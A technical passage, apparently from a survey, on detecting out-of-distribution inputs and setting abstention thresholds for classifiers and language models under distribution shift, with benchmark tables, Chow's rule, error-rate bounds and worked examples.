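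Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less robust. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without it, and found that it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain about a large and diverse set of images. Here the method improves detection of unknown classes but lowers accuracy on unfamiliar images of known ones, so improving abstention reduces robustness.

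An alternative is to add an "other" class and fill it with outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, without labels. Many such models can compute or approximate the density p(x), which suggests the score

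S(x) = −log p(x)

Detectors that flag inputs with low likelihood under a generative model can fail, although this approach seems the most principled because foreign inputs should be improbable under the training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A detector based on these likelihoods would therefore tend to flag the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

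Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the house-number images having similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 but varying less, which places them near the centre of the learned distribution, where the density is high. Samples can be rare even where the density is high. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but for large d almost all samples lie about √d away from it, because the region near the centre has so little volume.

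This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. The typicality score does so:

S(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) on familiar data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, provide a striking illustration with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity. They removed more and more of the high frequencies from test recordings. As the change became larger, the AUROC of the plain likelihood fell from 0.461 to 0.246 and then to 0.016, so it ranked almost every strongly filtered recording as more familiar than an unfiltered one. The AUROC of typicality rose from 0.507 to 0.975.

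Typicality also has problems, because whether an input counts as typical depends on which property one measures. Li and colleagues note that the centre of the Gaussian looks highly atypical by its distance from zero but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates.

Another explanation is that some models learn mostly the correlations between nearby pixels instead of the content of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in 2020 in normalizing flows, a kind of generative model. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure in a diffusion model, a more recent kind of image generator. It was trained only on ImageNet, but it could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, and its loss was useless for detecting them.

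Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect model of the training data would not be enough to decide whether x is foreign, because that requires the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs ranks x by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs very badly, but it ranks larger values as more foreign and gets an AUROC of 0.92. It does better because its ranking reflects which side the foreign inputs lie on, which can't be learned from familiar data.

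### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on image classifiers. The table gives AUROCs for some of them. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Activation shaping is a variant of the energy score that first removes most of the network's weaker activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
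|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Activation shaping | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

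In these tests every method did better on far shifts than on near ones, and on the full ImageNet the gap was often more than 10 points. No method was best on every test. Activation shaping was the best method for far shifts on ImageNet, but it was the worst in the table on CIFAR-10 and did much worse when the classifier was a transformer. More elaborate scores had improved detection more on far shifts than on near ones. On near shifts in ImageNet, the 2016 baseline was still within about two points of activation shaping.

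These tests treat only new classes as unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues then added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the familiar test data. A detector should accept a blurred dog but still flag an unknown animal. The AUROC of most methods on near shifts fell by more than 10%. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near shifts and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones.

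Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a system that abstains on every blurred dog gives up whatever robustness its classifier has. But the classifier was right on only 54% of the enlarged familiar set. The benchmark penalises a detector for flagging a blurred dog even when the classifier would have mistaken it for a cat, and a user who wants to avoid errors would want that image flagged.

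Benchmark scores also depend on how researchers choose the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that 93.7% to 99.3% of the images in older far-OOD test sets for ImageNet pass a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. This may be due as much to a weak similarity measure as to badly chosen images, but datasets with different labels clearly don't have to look different. The paper also finds that the best detector varies by subject area.

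*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a more basic mistake in a test on scanned documents, which used memos as the foreign class even though the model had trained on them. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this mistake is common in established benchmarks.

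### The case against classifier-based detection

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores will solve the underlying problem, because training teaches a classifier to separate its classes from one another but not from everything else. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has features the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

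A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. When the network was given images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A classifier's uncertainty about an input's label is different from the chance that the input is unlike the training data. Li and colleagues show that classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give, even though the photographs come from the same collection as the training data. When the researchers used the classifier's uncertainty to separate these photographs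 from photographs of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Features may lack the information needed to distinguish familiar inputs from foreign ones, or they may contain it in directions that the detector cannot identify. To measure the first problem, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and foreign inputs. A real detector never has the foreign ones. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but a nonlinear method might do better, so the oracle's error is only an estimate of the irreducible error.

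To measure the second failure, they used the foreign data to choose the most informative directions in feature space before computing the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped detect one foreign dataset made others harder to detect, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of foreign data the model will receive can't choose them in advance.

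In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found both failures outside image classification. They tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials. In each test, they split the materials by chemical composition or crystal structure, trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one as out-of-distribution. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.496 to 0.531.

Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the features of both groups, much like Li and colleagues' oracle. For three of the five properties, these classifiers did no better than chance, and a nonlinear version didn't help. The features had not preserved the differences between the two groups of materials. The researchers suggest that a network can predict stiffness, for example, from coarse quantities such as density, so it need not preserve the details that distinguish the groups. For the other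 two properties, the features contained some information that the detectors had missed, and in a few settings the classifiers separated the groups almost perfectly.

### Larger models and more data

If a narrow training task causes the problem, broader training should help, and it does to some extent. Li and colleagues tested a detector that applies a threshold to the maximum softmax probability, set so that 95% of familiar images pass. On ImageNet-OOD, it wrongly accepted 77% of foreign images with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data. On textures, the share fell from 66% to 48%. A detector that still misses about half of the foreign images is a poor safeguard.

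The features improved too, though slowly. Even with the largest model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best real detector still did much worse than the oracle. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a smaller DINOv2 model beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size in every detection test.

Some of the gain may come from pretraining on the same classes that the test treats as new. Li and colleagues tested several models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. These models had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than other models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Pretraining on the extra classes helps if the system will meet those classes in use, but the higher AUROC doesn't show that the system can detect classes it hasn't seen.

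More data of the same kind can even harm methods that rely on uncertainty about the network's weights, such as ensembles and Bayesian networks, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In Li and colleagues' small Bayesian experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew, even though the foreign inputs were just as different from the training data as before.

### Where detectors are useful

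Detectors are still useful. An AUROC of 0.957 on far shifts is good enough to catch many gross mistakes, such as a photograph of a plant sent to a system for reading X-rays. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can succeed when foreign inputs lie at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones. When developers know which shifts are likely, they can also use outlier exposure or an "other" class with suitable examples. Li and colleagues accept that an "other" class can work in that case, but doubt that developers often know which shifts to expect. Autonomous cars, for instance, keep meeting new kinds of foreign input.

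Bomatter and Gouk's EEG study suggests that generative models can be better detectors than Li and colleagues' results imply. Its best detector, Signal in the Noise, which they had introduced with a colleague, uses a generative model to convert recordings into what should be Gaussian noise, and flags a recording if the result doesn't look like it. When they resampled the test recordings at twice the expected rate, this method had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.383 for the maximum softmax probability. The latter scored so low because the classifier was more confident about the altered recordings than about the originals.

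They then used both scores to decide when a classifier should abstain from judging whether a recording was normal. The mixed data in the table contain the original recordings and an equal number of resampled ones.

| Abstention based on | Familiar data: coverage | Familiar data: accuracy | Mixed data: coverage | Mixed data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
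| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The detector kept accuracy stable by rejecting almost all of the resampled recordings, so it answered only half of the mixed data. The softmax probability helped identify ambiguous cases among familiar recordings but barely protected against the shift. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that the two scores serve different purposes and that a system should use both. They tested only artificial changes to the recordings, and they say shifts caused by a different patient population are much harder to define and measure.

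### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Someone who wants a system to abstain usually cares about avoiding wrong answers, and inputs unlike the training data matter only insofar as they lead to wrong answers. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a pencil drawing of a cat but mislabel a cat in an ordinary photograph because the animal is curled up and half hidden. A perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data would reject the drawing and accept the photograph.

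Suppose a mammography system reads 80 images from familiar machines and 20 from a new one. It misreads 8 of the familiar images and 10 of the new ones. With a perfect detector of images from the new machine, it abstains on all 20, which avoids 10 errors but also discards 10 correct readings. It still makes 8 errors on the 80 images it reads, a selective risk of 10%. With a perfect detector of its own errors, it abstains on 18 images and reads the other 82 correctly.

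Detecting shifted inputs and detecting errors are most alike under semantic shift, where every answer is wrong. Under covariate shift, they can be very different. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compares how detectable a shift is with how much accuracy it removes, using models that predict patients' survival and 16 combinations of task and shift. Some shifts were easy to detect but barely reduced accuracy, while others greatly reduced accuracy but were only moderately detectable. For one detector, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.05.

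Yu and colleagues found a closer connection in their materials data. Predictions were worse on the foreign group in 153 of 264 settings, and in those settings the size of the deterioration explained up to 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUROC. In the other 111 settings, predictions were at least as accurate on the foreign group as on the familiar one, so a detector that flagged the foreign group would have discarded usable predictions. An operator can't use this connection to decide in advance whether to trust a detector, because measuring the deterioration requires the correct answers for the foreign group.

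Detecting that an input is unlike the training data remains useful when an error detector might itself fail. In the EEG study, the softmax probability predicted errors well on familiar recordings except at the very highest confidence, where accuracy dropped again. The generative model never used the classifier's output, so it did not have this weakness and could serve as an independent check on the classifier's estimate of its own errors.

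### Language models

Language models that classify text show the same weaknesses as image classifiers. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model further trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed. At least 95% of pairs from a set based on image captions also passed, as did more than 80% of pairs from a set based on questions about Wikipedia. However, the caption set uses the same three labels as the training task, so BART may have answered many of its pairs correctly, and the failure to detect them is not evidence of that many errors.

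Near shifts are also hard to detect in text. Balachandran trained models on newsgroup posts and held back the group about Apple Macintosh hardware. The detectors' AUROCs on this group ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. A linear classifier given labelled examples from the group reached 0.882. Much of the information needed to detect the group was therefore present, but the detectors could not extract it without those examples.

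For a general-purpose language model, it is hard even to tell which inputs are unlike the training data. The training text is vast and often undisclosed, so an outsider can't check whether it contained a given question or a close paraphrase, or compute an input's distance to the training features. The model also writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so a semantic shift can't be defined as an input from a class outside that list. A test of supposedly novel questions may therefore include material from the training data, as ImageNet-OOD may for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

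Language models already assign probabilities to text, so likelihood can be used to look for inputs unlike the training data. But as with images, it can be misleading. Repetitive or formulaic text can be highly probable without resembling anything the model has learned to answer well, and an unusual name can make an easy question improbable.

An operator can instead collect a reference set, such as the questions that customers asked during a trial, and flag later questions that differ from it. This measures how far a question is from the trial questions, not from the training data. It can reveal that customers have started using the system for something new. But the model may answer the new questions well because its pretraining covered them, and it may still get a routine question from the trial wrong.

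## The rule for answering or abstaining, and what a shift does to it

A confidence score or a detector's score changes what a system does only after someone chooses the threshold at which it abstains. Chow (1957) treated this choice as a decision-theory problem for machines that read printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

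### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If p is the probability that the system's best answer is right, the expected cost of answering is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

while abstaining costs c whatever the input. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p is less than c, and the two cost the same when 1 − p equals c. The system should therefore answer only when

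p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as a referral, c is 0.2, and the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule doesn't require the exact value of p. When c is 0.2, the system should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train classifiers to determine only whether the probability of each class is above 1 − c.

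The rule requires p to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Many operators can't say how many abstentions are as bad as one error. They may instead set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as minimizing expected loss when the loss from abstaining is known. Let r(x) be the expected loss from answering input x. If every error has a loss of 1, r(x) is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The best system answers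 when r(x) is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. For inputs exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random. A confidence score doesn't have to equal r(x) to support this rule, as long as it puts the inputs in the same order.

The three goals respond differently to a shift, even if the system's probabilities are perfect. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for any input stays the same, and so does r(x). An operator with a fixed cost c can keep the old threshold because it doesn't depend on which inputs are common, but the thresholds for a fixed error rate or a fixed coverage do. Suppose half of the inputs have a 2% chance of error and the other half a 10% chance. A system allowed a 6% error rate can answer everything. If a shift raises the share of harder inputs to 90%, answering everything gives an error rate of 9.2%. To return to 6%, the system can answer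 all of the easier inputs but only one in nine of the harder ones, so coverage falls from 100% to 20%.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled data

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. At 100% coverage, the risk is the ordinary error rate. As coverage falls, the system drops its least confident answers first, and the risk falls if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. A score that ranks inputs at random gives a flat line.

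If the probabilities are correct, the operator can calculate this curve without labels. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate follows from how often the system rejects inputs at each threshold. For example, raising c from 0.10 to 0.11 admits the inputs with a 10% to 11% chance of error, so the operator can estimate how many errors they add by counting them. After a shift that leaves the system overconfident, the same calculation underestimates the error rate, and the operator cannot detect this without labels.

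Developers therefore usually estimate the curve from labelled data. The lowest threshold that gives 2% errors on a sample may do worse on later inputs, because the sample may have been a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, devised an algorithm that allows for luck. Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate r*, a small probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples. It sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search over the possible thresholds. At each one, it counts the n examples that the system would answer and the k errors among them, and finds the error rate b that solves

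Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, so b is an upper limit on the error rates that are compatible with the sample. The search tries ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, and each gets an equal share of δ. If b is below r*, the algorithm tries a lower threshold in order to answer more inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

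The allowance for luck is large when there are few examples. If the right side is 0.001, the upper limit on the error rate is 6.7% for a system that makes no errors in 100 answers and 0.7% for one that makes none in 1,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the algorithm, with δ at 0.001, to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy. For a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which was harder, a ResNet-50 could answer 65% of images with a target of 10%, 49% with a target of 5%, and only 26% with a target of 2%. None of the error rates on the test images exceeded its upper limit.

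The limit is valid even if the confidence score ranks the inputs badly, although the system may then be able to answer very few of them. But the labelled examples and the later inputs must come from the same distribution, which standard conformal methods also assume. After a shift, the error rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

### The old threshold after a shift

A hypothetical system gets 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs right when it answers them all. Its developers choose a threshold at which it answers 800 of them and gets 8 wrong. After a shift, it would get 400 of 1,000 inputs wrong if it answered them all. The table shows two ways its confidence might respond to the shift.

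| Situation | Answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| After the shift, confidence falls as it should | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| After the shift, confidence barely moves | 750 | 225 | 30% |

In the last row, the score still contains some information about errors. The system would have been wrong on 175 of the 250 inputs it declines, or 70%, compared with 30% of those it answers. If the system ranks inputs as well as the one in the row above, its 400 most confident answers contain only 4 errors, so a stricter threshold that kept only those answers would bring the error rate back to 1%.

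The operator still has to discover that the threshold needs changing and find a new one. The abstention rate gives little warning, since it has only risen from 20% to 25%. Checking 20 of the new answers would probably reveal the problem, because about 6 of them would be wrong. Confirming that a new threshold works takes many more labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate at one particular threshold is below 1%, the operator needs 299 answers with no errors. At 40% coverage, that means collecting about 750 new inputs and labelling the 299 that the system answers. Even then, a system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass this test only one time in twenty, so the sample would have to be larger in practice.

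An operator can control coverage without labels, but this doesn't control the error rate. After this shift, the system's answers are correct for only 600 of the 1,000 inputs. If the operator adjusts the threshold to keep coverage at 80%, at least 200 of the 800 answers will be wrong, however good the ranking is.

### Familiar and foreign questions together

Moving the threshold works only if the score ranks errors well across all the inputs the system receives. When these include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a score can rank errors well within each group but poorly across the mixture.

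Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this with a language model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which were based on news articles, trivia and other material. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other datasets and 18% in the fifth.

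The model's highest softmax probability was lower on out-of-domain questions than on SQuAD questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on out-of-domain questions. Any threshold that suited one kind of question was therefore wrong for the other.

Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the first model's five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from one of the foreign datasets. The test questions came from a different foreign dataset, because developers may have some unusual questions but not the ones users will later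 ask. The table gives coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of foreign datasets.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreign questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with Monte Carlo dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |
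| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the calibrator on the foreign examples worked better than adding them to the question-answering model's training data, which gave coverage of 51.8% and 22.8% with the softmax probability as the score. But at 90% accuracy, even the best calibrator answered only about half as many questions as a perfect ranking would have allowed.

Part of the calibrator's advantage came from telling the datasets apart. When it could not use passage length, which differs greatly between them, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When the test questions were all familiar or all foreign, the calibrator was barely better than the softmax probability. It worked best when the foreign questions in training resembled those in the test. Training on trivia questions with web passages helped with other questions of that kind, but no dataset helped much with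 HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

When Kamath and colleagues used examples from the same foreign dataset they tested on, however, training the question-answering model on them gave a better risk–coverage curve than training a calibrator. A team with labelled data from the new setting may therefore gain more by making the model robust to that setting than by improving its abstention.

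In later work, the language model makes the decision itself. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it, and report that this learned decision generalized to the out-of-distribution data they tested.

### Rejecting errors and foreign inputs with one score

In Kamath and colleagues' test, the model could answer many of the foreign questions correctly. When the foreign inputs belong to unknown classes, every answer to them is wrong, but the best available out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can still be a poor choice for deciding when to abstain. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) shows why. An OOD detector is supposed to accept every familiar image, even one that the classifier gets wrong, so a score can become a better detector by ranking the classifier's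 errors closer to its right answers.

Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and used nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection as foreign images. They found that the energy score was better than the maximum softmax probability at telling foreign images from familiar ones, but no better at telling foreign images from correctly classified ones. It was also worse at separating right answers from errors on familiar images, so it was the worse score for abstention.

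Their own method, SIRC, keeps the softmax probability S₁ and lowers the score when the network's features look unusual:

C = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

Here S₂ is a measure of the features that tends to be lower on foreign images, such as the sum of their absolute values. The parameter a is set to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average S₂, the exponential term is only 0.05, so the softmax probability largely determines the score. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the term is 7.4, and an image with a softmax probability of 0.9 gets the same score as one with an average S₂ and a probability of 0.2.

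SIRC matched or beat the softmax probability on a wide range of foreign datasets and convolutional networks. But its formula gives the highest possible score to any image with a softmax probability of exactly 1, whatever the image's features, so SIRC could still miss the extreme overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved. Xia and Bouganis also found that the relative performance of different scores depended on the proportion of foreign images, which operators can't control and rarely know.

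In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) included covariate-shifted inputs as well as photographs of unknown classes. They report that their new confidence scores were more effective and reliable than existing ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still described covariate shift as an underexplored problem for selective classification.

### Why rescaling confidence doesn't improve the ranking

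The perfect ranking in Kamath and colleagues' table provides a general benchmark. If a classifier has accuracy a without abstention, the accuracy of its answers at coverage c can be at most

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

because a perfect ranking puts every right answer before every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this bound the selective classification gap. A classifier with 60% accuracy that gets 70% of its answers right at 75% coverage has a gap of 10 percentage points, since the bound there is 80%.

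They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. The first comes from ambiguous inputs, which even the best possible classifier would sometimes get wrong. The second arises when the model is too simple to approximate that classifier, and the third when its score ranks inputs in the wrong order. The fourth is statistical error from a limited sample, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The fifth covers practical imperfections, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift. The bound on the part due to shift depends on the distance between the training and test distributions, so an operator can't calculate it without data from the new setting. The terms can also interact, since a shift may damage the ranking too.

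Many recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence score. If the function turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.70, the first input still ranks above the second. At any given coverage, the system answers the same inputs with the same errors as before, so recalibration can't improve the risk–coverage curve. Some methods make the curve worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores in a range with a single value, so the system can no longer rank the inputs within that range. Recalibration can still help an operator who sets the threshold by Chow's rule, because it changes which inputs score above 1 − c.

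Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a highest softmax probability of 0.91, and one with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has 0.88. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.69 and 0.73, which reverses their order. The effect is usually small. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while deep ensembles reduced it the most.

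Improving the ranking requires information that the original score doesn't contain. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator also used passage length, so it could give different scores to two questions with the same highest softmax probability.

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. As the shifts became stronger, the accuracy of the answers fell further below the bound. The bound depends on accuracy without abstention, so a shift that reduces this accuracy lowers the best result a selective classifier can achieve and also leaves the classifier further from it.

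### Groups that abstention makes worse off

Selective risk averages over all the answers given, so it can fall while the error rate rises for some kinds of input. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

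Jones and colleagues divided each of five datasets into groups by the correct answer and the misleading cue. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy in the worst group fell. On Multi-NLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On the other three datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Results were similar when abstentions were based on Monte Carlo dropout.

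To explain this, the researchers give each input a margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains when the margin is between −τ and τ. Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. Without abstention, the model is right on 84% of the first group and 31% of the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group and falls to 18% in the second. In the second group, the most confident answers are mostly errors, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

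These results come from in-distribution data, but they also show how a threshold can stop limiting errors after a shift. If the group without chest tubes becomes more common, selective risk rises even if the model's output for each patient stays the same. Raising the threshold may not reduce that risk, and may increase it, if the model is most confident in that group when it is wrong.

Jones and colleagues had more success with group DRO, a training method that aims for good accuracy in the group where the model does worst instead of good average accuracy. The resulting models had similar accuracy in every group without abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in all of them. Abstention helped every group here only after training had made the model more robust to differences between groups. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and developers often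 don't have that information.

### The cost of lost accuracy

Chow's costs let us compare a loss of accuracy with the abstentions that compensate for it. In the invented example, suppose each error has a cost of 1 and each abstention a cost of 0.1. On familiar inputs, the system makes 8 errors and abstains 200 times, for a total cost of 28. After the shift, the system whose confidence falls as it should makes 4 errors and abstains 600 times, for a total of 64. Its error rate on the cases it answers is still 1%, but it sends three times as many cases to people. The system whose confidence barely changes has a total cost of 250.

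A perfect error detector would abstain on exactly the 400 inputs that the shifted system gets wrong, for a total loss of 40, which is still more than the imperfect system's loss of 28 before the shift. A robust system that kept its original accuracy and ranking would stay at 28. If users accept errors in 1% of answers, the highest possible coverage is 91% at 90% accuracy, 61% at 60% accuracy, and 30% at 30% accuracy.

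Recent evidence from language models also suggests that improving accuracy should come first. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to abstain with models whose answers pass through an external confidence threshold. They measured error rates at the same coverage, since a model that answers only 5% of questions can easily look more reliable than one that answers 80%. At a given coverage, a system can lower its error rate only by answering more questions correctly or by better selecting which answers to withhold.

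On three sets of factual questions, a good external confidence score was about as effective for choosing which questions to decline as a model trained to abstain. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.6% of the questions declined using the score and 84.3% of those declined by the trained model. The trained model's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and applied a confidence threshold afterwards. This gave a lower error rate than applying a threshold to the original model in 81 of 90 comparisons. But accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the confidence estimator had to be trained on the newly trained model's answers.

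## What can be guaranteed when the new distribution is unknown

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound on the error rate holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A guarantee that holds under a shift needs a different assumption about the new inputs, because the available data can't rule out the worst case.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a system classifies scans as healthy or diseased, and its developers have labelled scans from an old hospital and unlabelled scans from a new one. Their data would be identical in two possible worlds. In world A, the system classifies 90% of the new scans correctly. In world B, the correct label of every new scan is the opposite of its label in world A, so the system classifies only 10% correctly.

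Any confidence score computed from those data is therefore also the same in both worlds. If the average confidence on the new scans is c, it differs from the accuracy by |c − 0.9| in world A and by |c − 0.1| in world B. These gaps add up to at least 0.8, so the average confidence is off by at least 40 percentage points in one of the worlds. Ranking the answers by confidence is no more reliable, because every right answer in world A is an error in world B, and an AUROC of 0.8 in one becomes 0.2 in the other. For the same reason, the selective risks in the two worlds add up to 100% whichever scans the system answers, so it can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both only by answering none.

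Under covariate shift, world B is impossible for any kind of scan that the old hospital also produced, because the old labels still apply. Both worlds remain possible for kinds of scan that the old hospital never produced.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

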